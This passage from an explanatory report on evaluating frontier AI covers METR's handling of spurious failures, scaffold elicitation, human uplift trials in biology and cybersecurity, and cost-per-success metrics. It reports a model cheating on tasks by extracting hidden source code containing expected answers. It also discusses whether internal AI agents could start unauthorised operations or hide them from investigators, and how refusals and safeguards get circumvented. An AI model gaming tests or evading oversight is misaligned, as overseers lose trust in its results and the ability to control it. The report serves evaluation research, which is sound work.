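Evaluators stop working on the development set when they have dealt with all spurious failures and all other major types of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may also stop after addressing the five most important ones.

When a spurious failure occurs on the test set, evaluators may remove the cause and rerun the task, fix the failure by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is clearly right if the agent has read out the hidden password and the scoring program rejects it because of a stray space. METR found this kind of fault in its tests of Claude Code and Codex, and rescored the runs. But an agent that stopped at the login page to ask for permission has not shown that it could do the rest of the task, so letting it continue gives much better evidence than counting the run as a success.

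Evaluators will sometimes misjudge a real failure as spurious, so it matters whether they rerun spurious failures or count them as successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and evaluators wrongly classify a third of its failures as spurious. If they rerun those tasks once, the measured rate rises to 37%. If they count the runs as successes, it rises to 53%.

METR worries more about evaluators who want a low score, such as a developer hoping to avoid safeguards. If the total is markedly lower after evaluators have removed or repeated runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may alter and rerun a task because a success looks spurious only if they find a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task is easier than they thought. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check how they classified each failure. When they finish, the evaluators declare that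 they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to improve it.

METR called these rules informed guesses based on experience, since it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR hoped that a small, practised team could do the work within a month, and warned that the result might still be too high or too low. Its routine evaluations now follow a shorter version, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

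### Whether an attacker would make the same repairs

Correcting failures in this way makes sense only if people outside the evaluation could correct them too. METR argues that a thief could fine-tune a stolen model, and that users of a widely available model will try many approaches. The argument is sound for bugs in the evaluators' own software, which an attacker's set-up won't contain, and for general advice in the prompt, which any attentive person could supply.

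The argument for discounting spurious failures is weaker for refusals. METR classes refusals as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove them, but an attacker needs the model's weights or a fine-tuning service to do that. Someone who can only send the model messages has to get around its refusals by rewording requests, and the provider may notice and close the account. A score with refusals removed is therefore a better guide to what a thief or a rogue employee could do than to what an ordinary customer could do. Evaluators can also try each change on practice tasks and see at once from the score whether it helped. A person attacking a server gets similar feedback, but a person planning a laboratory experiment does not.

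An attacker may also repair failures that METR does not repair. Someone who already knows how the server encrypts its passwords can explain the encryption in the prompt and get further than the agent did in the test. Evaluators could make their scores easier to interpret by publishing a list of their repairs, with the access and skill each one required.

### METR's evaluations of o1

METR had to test OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, with scaffolds designed for older models. According to the first version of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on August 26, the smaller o1-mini on August 28 and o1-preview itself on September 3. It tested them until September 9, so it had about two weeks in all and six days with o1-preview.

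With a basic scaffold, both models did worse than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had trouble using tools and responding to results, but they wrote sensible plans and gave good advice. METR therefore changed the scaffold so that the two models advised other models, and the resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the basic scaffold. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, because a little work had raised the scores so much and more would probably have raised them further.

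The same thing happened with an early version of the full o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), rewritten in December for the full model, reports that o1 with the basic scaffold again trailed a public model. After slight changes to the scaffold, including a choice among six options at each step, o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and matched people who had two hours per attempt. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious. If an agent fails half its runs and 70% of those failures are spurious, fixing them all could leave its success rate anywhere from 50% to 85%, because a repaired run may still fail for a real reason. METR also did not know which tool-use formats o1 had learned in training, which OpenAI could have told it. OpenAI described its own tests of dangerous abilities as a lower bound too, since other prompts, scaffolds or training might bring out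 more.

A longer evaluation would have narrowed the range but might not have produced an upper bound. Evaluators can go beyond prompting and fine-tune a model on examples of good work, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives ordinary reasons why this may fall short. The model may do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or it may need more examples than the evaluators have.

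### Access in later evaluations

By June 2026, METR was getting more help from OpenAI. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers. Cheating was now a bigger difficulty than elicitation. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these estimates robust. The refinement done before the test may have contributed to the cheating, because METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often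 a model cheats.

Better access does not help if the tasks are too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so extra weeks of prompt work would not have made the estimate much more precise.

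METR has since changed what it tries to bound. For a report on the risks from AI agents inside four large developers, it studied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this access allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The limit was that the agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It applies to those companies and depends on their ability to investigate as well as on the models. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than testing one model at release, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October 2026.

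### Standardising the work

AISI's elicitation checklist standardises the procedure. Researchers first establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They guard against leaks between the refinement and test data. They also fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. They record the results in a common format, including changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat failed ideas. Readers who know that a prompt was the best of 20 can also estimate how much of its score may be luck. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, and two teams could follow such a checklist but do very different amounts of work.

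Evaluators could instead fix the number of hours spent refining prompts and scaffolds. This would make comparisons between similar models fairer, but a new kind of model such as o1 would be at a disadvantage, because the team would spend much of the time learning how to use it. To check whether the time was adequate, the team could save its set-up after 10, 40 and 160 hours and run all three versions on the test set at the end. If the score is still rising at 160 hours, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

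Automatic prompt optimisation replaces most of the labour with computing. A program writes variants of a prompt, scores them on the development set, keeps the best and varies those again. Anyone can repeat the procedure with another model, but it needs automatic scoring, and a program that only rewrites prompts will not fix a broken tool. A held-out test set is also essential because the program tries so many variants. The best of 1,000 equally good prompts, scored independently on 100 tasks each, would score about 15 points above its true success rate.

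In an open competition, many teams refine prompts and scaffolds for the same model, and the organisers score their entries on hidden tasks. This comes closest to what happens after a release, and the result depends less on any one team's talent. But picking the winner from many entries brings back the selection error, so the organisers need to retest the winner on fresh tasks. When the ability is dangerous, they would also have to vet the teams and use harmless stand-in tasks, or the competition would produce a tested guide to misuse.

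Giving every model the same set-up can also favour some models over others. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Gundlach and colleagues recommend predicting typical performance with the scaffold that people will actually use, and finding maximum performance by taking the best result from several scaffolds.

### The evaluator's skill and the model's ability

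A score always reflects both the model and its scaffold, so a high score after a month of refinement partly measures the evaluators' skill. Evaluators can test how much the scaffold contributes by giving it to other models. When METR did this with the scaffold it had adapted to o1-preview, the changes had smaller and mixed effects on the other models, so most of the improvement came from abilities of o1-preview that the basic scaffold had not brought out. The held-out test set provides another check, because a scaffold that only contains the answers to the development tasks will not help with new ones.

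If a much weaker model also breaks into the practice server with the new scaffold, the objection is correct, and most of the skill comes from the scaffold. The scaffold could still do harm, because an attacker could combine it with any freely available model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that protecting scaffolds from theft may be as important as protecting models, and point out that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026.

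## Trials with human users: time to success, number of attempts and user skill

Evaluators who spend weeks refining a prompt have time and skills that most users lack. A beginner who attacks a practice server with a chatbot's help has to write the prompts, notice wrong answers and decide when to start again. Trials with human users measure the combined effect of the model's ability and the user's. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. They can compare how many people succeed, how many attempts they need and how long they take. Times are the hardest to compare, because many participants never succeed.

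### Averaging times when some people never succeed

Suppose five beginners each have up to 40 hours to break into the practice server with a model's help. Person A gets in after 4 hours, B after 10 and D after 20. C gives up after 12 hours, and E is still trying when the study ends. Statisticians say that C's time is "censored", or cut off, at 12 hours and E's at 40.

The Kaplan–Meier curve uses each person's record for as long as that person takes part. It estimates S(t), the share of people who have not yet succeeded after t hours. The curve starts at 1, and at each success the researchers multiply its current value by

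1 − d/n

Here n is the number of people still trying just before that moment, and d is the number who then succeed. For the five beginners:

| Hours | Event | Still trying just before | Calculation | Not yet successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A succeeds | 5 | 1 × 4/5 | 80% |
| 10 | B succeeds | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 | 60% |
| 12 | C gives up | 3 | no change | 60% |
| 20 | D succeeds | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 | 30% |
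| 40 | Study ends for E | 1 | no change | 30% |

The curve gives a 70% chance of success within 40 hours. Counting C as a failure would give 60%, and leaving C out would give 75%. The method assumes that C, after 12 hours, had the same chance of succeeding as the two people who carried on, one of whom succeeded. If C gave up because the task was hopeless, 70% is too high.

To get a single figure in hours, researchers calculate the restricted mean time, which is the average time until success or the end of the study, whichever comes first. It equals the area under the curve up to the limit τ:

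restricted mean = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt

For the five beginners this is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3, or 20.8 hours. The three who succeeded took only 11.3 hours on average.

Averaging only the times of people who succeeded can even reverse a comparison. Suppose five other beginners have the internet but no model. One gets in after 8 hours, and four are still trying after 40. Among those who succeeded, the average time is 8 hours without the model and 11.3 with it. The model appears to slow people down because two more people got in with it, and their longer times raised the average. The restricted means are 33.6 hours without the model and 20.8 with it.

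A weakness of the restricted mean is that it depends on the time limit. If both studies had stopped after 10 hours, the means would have been 9.6 and 8.8 hours, and the model would have seemed to make little difference. The measure also changes little when few people succeed. If only 5% of a group succeed, the group's restricted mean is at least 95% of the limit, however quickly they did it.

Researchers can draw the same curve with attempts in place of hours. The share of people who have succeeded by their k-th attempt is a human counterpart of pass@k, except that people learn from their earlier attempts.

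### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on biology tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave them goals, safety training and harmless materials, but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used models.

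The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that the models cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to about 17% (95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates: 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%.

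The times for each task are restricted means in calendar days. Their limits range from 23 to 53 days because some tasks became available later than others.

| Task | Effect of models on success rate | Days, internet only | Days, with models | Median attempts to succeed, internet only | Median attempts to succeed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | +4.2 points | 14.5 | 11.3 | 8 | 5 |
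| Cell culture | +13.6 points | 39.3 | 33.3 | 4 | 3 |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 points | 41.8 | 42.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | +6.3 points | 37.0 | 35.6 | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 points | 22.9 | 22.1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 51.9 | 52.0 | – | – |

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner by restricted mean. Six days contain about four sessions, or 16 hours in the laboratory, and participants divided those hours among several tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the times as a sign of overall efficiency, not of the speed of work on one task. The gap between medians was 14 days, since half the group with models had succeeded by day 31 and half the internet group by day 45. But only 55% of the internet group ever succeeded, so its curve reached the halfway mark late, and a few more failures would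 have left it with no median. The restricted mean is the safer figure because it uses the whole curve.

Luck could still explain some of the difference. Hong and colleagues compared times for six outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. If models had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one difference as significant as the one for cell culture would appear about 11% of the time. The attempt counts are weaker evidence than the times because attempts needed to succeed can be counted only for people who succeeded, the same flaw as in an average time that includes only those people.

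Participants with models also got further into the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Hong and colleagues also pooled the success rates for all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with no effect.

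### What the laboratory users did with the models

Participants sent the models about 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the study. Usage varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. The heaviest user therefore used fewer tokens in eight weeks than the 2.5 million that AISI's low cap allows an agent in a single run, although the two counts may not cover the same things. Two-fifths of participants never uploaded an image, even though models can comment on a photograph of an experiment.

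Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and more success. But they did not assign the amount of use at random, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. By contrast, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, while access to models multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Previous experience with models made no significant difference.

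The models helped most where they could give step-by-step instructions. For DNA assembly, they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones, because a beginner cannot easily tell a wrong list from a right one. Over the course of the study, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

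All participants received four hours of training in using models. More training might have brought better results, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

### Network attacks with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in cybersecurity, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks from beginning to end. Half could use models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds.

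Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the models gave novices enough basic skill or motivation to get started but did not help them equally at every later stage.

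Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not significant, and they may be biased because they include only people who finished. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the people who finish in each group may still differ. Perhaps only the most able novices finished without AI, while some weaker ones also finished with it. The true speed-up for novices would then be larger than 2.2 times. The bias would run the other way if AI caused some slow but persistent people to give up. A Kaplan–Meier curve for everyone who started would avoid this problem.

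Refusals added to the effort. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A benchmark that sends each question once would record a refusal as a failure, but a refusal may only delay a persistent user. AISI also measures the strength of safeguards by the hours experts need to get around them. It reports a 40-fold difference between two models but does not describe its method.

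The trial's results were out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Human participants had been given eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

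This is stronger evidence about the models than about novices. The researchers operated the agents themselves, and no group of beginners tried to do the same. A beginner would have to install the software and notice when a program had stalled. That seems fairly easy, but only a trial could show how many people would manage it. At least one of the attempts also didn't start fresh, because a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. Even so, the change since the trial is too large for these details to explain. In the trial, people had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, while the agents typed the commands, read the results and tried again.

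### When the model does better without the user

The clearest sign that users can limit a model's performance comes from biology tasks done at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked on written and multiple-choice questions, switching between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and design tasks, with each person working under only one of the two conditions.

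Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but this figure is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer. The share of correct answers was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The uplift is large on either measure, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a design task that mostly involved reading and applying the main scientific paper, which every participant had received. People without models did about as well on that task.

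Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices with only the internet 5%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. The result therefore shows what novices can do with models and ample time, not that they knew more than the experts.

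The models often did better still when they worked alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. Yang and colleagues' formula for revision also applies to a person reviewing a model's answers, who can correct wrong answers or spoil right ones. If all the novices on the molecular biology test had started with the best model's answers, they would have had to spoil about half of the correct ones to score 25%, or more if they also corrected any wrong ones. In practice, they probably never received some of the correct answers, because they used a weaker model or asked a worse question.

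The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best model after seeing the scores. A novice with access to several models doesn't know which one will do best on a particular test. But most participants seem to have trusted the models too little. More than four-fifths tried to check the answers, about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring to a model helps only when it is right more often than the user, as it was here.

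On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The novices could search the web, ask follow-up questions and compare several models, whereas each model alone answered a single prompt. This suggests that people can improve on a model's own performance, but the evidence is weak because a few participants found the full questions online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that test early.

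Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. Participants who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Someone choosing among many plans would therefore often be certain of a wrong one. The models raised both accuracy and confidence, so a user might be more willing to act on a plan that was still probably wrong.

### Why trials and benchmarks disagree

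In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, but models of that generation did not significantly raise completion of the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. In a post for METR, a coauthor of the trial writes that it may underestimate what people could do with the same models after months of practice or with better tools built on them.

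Benchmarks can overestimate a model's value to a beginner because experts write the questions precisely and include all the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter. Benchmarks also end with the answer, while in a laboratory someone has to carry it out. Suppose a model gives correct advice for each of ten stages 95% of the time. It will score very well on a test of single stages, but a user who can't recognise an error will get correct advice for all ten only about 60% of the time, even before counting any mistakes in the laboratory work.

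A trial can also show more benefit than a benchmark suggests. A patient beginner may get into the practice server even with a model that succeeds only once in fifty tries. A model that never completes an attack alone may explain the first steps well enough for a person to do the rest, much as Aguirre and colleagues found with onboarding. Users can combine models, correct a misunderstanding or look up a missing fact.

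Benchmarks and uplift trials could disagree even with perfect measurement, because a benchmark measures how well a model performs and an uplift trial measures how much the model changes people's performance. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly provides no uplift if people can answer the same 90% with a search engine. Zhang and colleagues saw something close to this when they gave every participant the main paper. A model with a modest score can provide a lot of uplift if the information is hard to find or understand. Trials miss effects when tasks are too easy or too hard, as when nearly everyone in RAND's trial failed the harder attacks.

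Laboratory work and desk work also differ in what the user contributes. At a desk, a novice can copy the model's answer and get full marks, so a better model raises the score directly, whereas in the laboratory the novice's manual skill and observation limit the result. Better models will probably raise novices' scores faster at a desk than in the laboratory, unless the models also get better at teaching manual skills or a machine takes over the manual work.

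Trials with human users take too long to keep up with new models. The METR post says that four people worked on the laboratory trial for more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, but evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model. The post therefore proposes running large trials about every six months to check how well quicker tests predict what people can do. Developers would release models based on the quicker tests, then tighten the safeguards if the next trial revealed a problem. This would not work for a model with public weights, because nobody can recall it.

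### Trials with experts

None of the three large studies of novices tested a model released in 2026. Some of the newest evidence comes from developers' own tests, which mostly involve experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, reports a controlled trial with 33 participants. Biologists with doctorates wrote plans for biological scenarios. Those who used models scored 0.64 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

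In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described an exercise that separated knowledge of the subject from skill with models. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to use the model to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Independent experts graded the plans.

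The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. In the usual trial with novices, it is hard to know whether poor results come from weak prompting or weak knowledge of biology. In this exercise a second person supplied the prompting skill, so the results are closer to what a well-organised group could achieve.

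The trial cannot show how much of the result came from the model, because no team worked without it. Generalists might have come close to specialists on this task even without the model. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but they had not tried, so their opinion is a poor substitute for a control group. There were also only two specialist teams, so one unusually weak or strong team could decide the comparison.

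Anthropic also asked outside experts to develop harmful scenarios with the model and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, and a 4 means its insights were comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The ratings may differ because the experts used different prompts, applied different standards or chose different problems, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

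Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice usually caught its errors, which included guessed quantities and figures that were wrong by a factor of ten. Other users carried the errors into their plans. The model tended to start with optimistic plans and dismiss practical obstacles, but it readily changed the plans when a user challenged it. Some of Anthropic's research fellows, who had scientific training, also took part. They found they needed their expertise to ask questions that brought out useful information, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

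This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices lost points on multiple-choice questions by doubting a model that was usually right. In a long plan, one uncaught error can ruin the result, so a user who accepts everything can fail even if the model is right about almost every detail. The best user would accept most of the advice and challenge the few parts that are wrong, which requires knowledge a novice lacks.

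Even these results soon applied to an older model. Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.2, by November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Whether novice or expert uplift matters more

Researchers disagree about which users to study first. One argument for starting with novices is that far more people lack the skills for a serious attack than have them, so a model that removes the need for skill could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers. Their trial also provides tentative evidence of "skill-levelling", in which weaker users gain more than stronger ones.

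The argument for testing experts is that they start much closer to success. They can recognise a wrong answer, ask better questions and carry out the practical work, so a model that is still too unreliable to help a beginner may already help them. Experts could therefore cause harm earlier, and a trial with novices would give a late warning. The METR post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, because teams of experts could use models to develop new weapons, whereas the laboratory trial tested only whether novices could carry out established procedures. Such studies are harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

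Evidence is mixed on whether novices or skilled people gain more from using a model. In RAND's trial, novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, which scored accuracy on planning tasks on a ten-point scale, biologists with doctorates who had the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it. Among students, the difference was 0.25 points. Each group had 50 people, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both patterns are plausible, because skilled people have little left to gain on an easy task but are the only ones who know enough to use the help on a hard one.

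A larger gain per person does not settle the matter, because the extra risk also depends on how many people try:

extra successes = number of people who try × increase in each person's chance of success

Suppose 10,000 novices try something harmful, and a model raises each one's chance of success from zero to one in 10,000. That adds one success on average. If 50 experts try and the model raises their chance from 10% to 14%, that adds two. The experts account for more of the added successes, even though their chance rose by less than half and the novices' rose from zero. With 100,000 novices, the novices would account for more, adding ten. Trials can estimate how much a model raises each person's chance, but not how many people would try. The harm from each success may also differ, since an expert could attempt something that no novice would think of.

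How much user skill matters depends on the field. In cybersecurity, Sperisen and colleagues' agents needed so little from their operators that a novice and an expert might get nearly the same result on the challenges tested. In laboratory biology, people still do the physical work and have to catch the model's mistakes, so their skill still matters. To measure how much, researchers need novices and experts to attempt the same tasks, with and without a model. RAND's trial did this for two skill levels, but its estimates were too uncertain to show which group gained more. Every team in Anthropic's crop exercise had the model, so researchers could compare the groups' results but not how much each group gained from using it.

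## Converting attempts and hours into expected cost

An agent may succeed in 2% of its test runs, while human users in a trial may need 20 hours to succeed. Evaluators need a common unit to compare these results or to add a user's effort to a model's. Money is the obvious choice because runs and working hours both have a price.

### The cost of one success

Expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. Suppose a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, and someone keeps trying until a run works. They pay c for the first run. With probability 1 − p it fails, and they can expect to pay the whole amount again. The expected total E is therefore

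E = c + (1 − p)E

which gives E = c/p. A model that breaks into the practice server once in fifty runs costs, on average, fifty times the price of a run.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting this figure alongside the success rate, and gives results for a leading model on two of the company's cybersecurity challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
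|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the model's success rate translates into a manageable cost, even if the rate is so low (1.7%, for example) that the model seems barely able to do the task.

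The $224 is an average, and someone who budgets that much may still get no successes. On the first challenge, half of all attackers would succeed within 41 runs, or about $156. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 175 runs, or about $667. On the second challenge, the same chance takes 71 runs and about $2,850. When success rates are this low, reaching a 95% chance always costs about three times the expected cost per success.

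The estimate also depends on how many successes the evaluators saw. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, but Irregular does not state the number of runs. If there was only one success, the 95% interval for the success rate under a uniform prior is about 1% to 20%, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $200 to $4,100.

The limit on each run also affects the cost. Successful runs are cheaper because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit, which was 100 steps on the first challenge and 1,000 on the second. If every successful run on the second challenge had finished before costing $15, an attacker who stopped all runs at $15 would pay about $350 per success instead of $965. But a limit that is too low cuts off runs that would have succeeded.

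If no attempt succeeds, c/p can't be calculated, but the amount spent still gives a lower bound on the expected cost per success. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about nc/3, or a third of what the evaluators spent. If they spent $10,000 on many failed runs, they can say with 95% confidence that a success costs more than about $3,300 on average with that set-up. Irregular therefore wants evaluators who report an unsolved task to say how much they spent on it, including on tools and human help. It also treats zero successes as a likely sign of a real limit on the model's ability, but a few dozen failures are too few to show such a limit.

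### Adding human labour

Human work adds two kinds of cost. Refining the prompt and scaffold costs a fixed amount F, which someone who wants N successes can spread over all of them. Checking costs an amount h for every output that a person reviews. If a person reviews them all, then

cost per success = F/N + (c + h)/p

Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 on tuning the prompt for Irregular's first challenge, and the success rate rises from 1.7% to 5%. The running cost per success falls from $224 to $76, a saving of $148, so the attacker recovers the $2,000 after about 14 successes. Someone who wants only one success would do better to keep the original prompt and pay for more runs. Someone who gets the tuned prompt for free pays $76 per success from the start.

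A test of a cyberattack usually needs no human checking, but many other tasks do. If an expert had to spend an hour on each output at $100 an hour, one success at the original rate would cost about $6,100, with the model accounting for less than 4% of that. The same $2,000 of tuning would then save about $4,000 on the first success alone. The more checking costs, the more worthwhile it is to raise the success rate rather than find a cheaper model. An automatic filter that discards hopeless outputs also saves money, as long as few failed outputs get past it to the expert.

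### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio, c/p, to compare language models on ordinary questions, and calculates it separately for each problem. Because the ratio is infinite for a problem the model never solves, the paper also estimates what a qualified human would charge, assuming that the human always gets the answer right. It then uses the lower cost for each problem, model or human, so the average stays finite.

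The cheapest model depended on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer cost about $0.00005 with the small model Llama 3.1 8B and about $0.02 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. For problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, it cost $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1. Llama solved so few of these that a person had to do most of the work. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, small models became somewhat more attractive because it cost less to have a person solve the problems they failed.

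They also tested whether methods that raise accuracy are worth the extra computing. Having a model revise its own answers cut costs by about 25% on a set of difficult science questions and by 7% on a test of social bias, but did not help on the other four datasets. Taking a majority vote among three or four answers never reduced the cost. Voting cannot lower c/p, the expected cost of a correct answer, for any model. Three answers cost three times as much as one, but the vote can be right only if at least one of them is, and the chance of that is at most 3p.

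Voting can lower the cost per success when a person has to check the result, because they check only the winning answer. Suppose an answer costs one cent, a check costs $5, and voting among three answers raises the success rate from 60% to 64.8%. The cost per success then falls from $8.35 to $7.76.

Leaving out the cost of checking also makes random guessing look far cheaper than it is. Erol and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to choose answers at random on the science questions, which have four options each. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best model that was not guessing. The guesser is right about once in four tries and each try costs almost nothing, but nobody can use a correct guess without knowing which one it is. If each check costs $5, a correct answer from the guesser costs about $20, while one from a model that is right 75% of the time costs about $6.67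 in checking, plus the cost of running the model. Erol and colleagues suggest remedies such as excluding guessers, penalising failed attempts, or requiring several correct answers in a row.

### Trying the model first and redoing the work if it fails

OpenAI included human checking in its analysis of GDPval, a benchmark built from the real work of people in 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and engineers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, consider a professional who gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the work by hand if the result isn't good enough:

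expected cost = M + R + (1 − w)H

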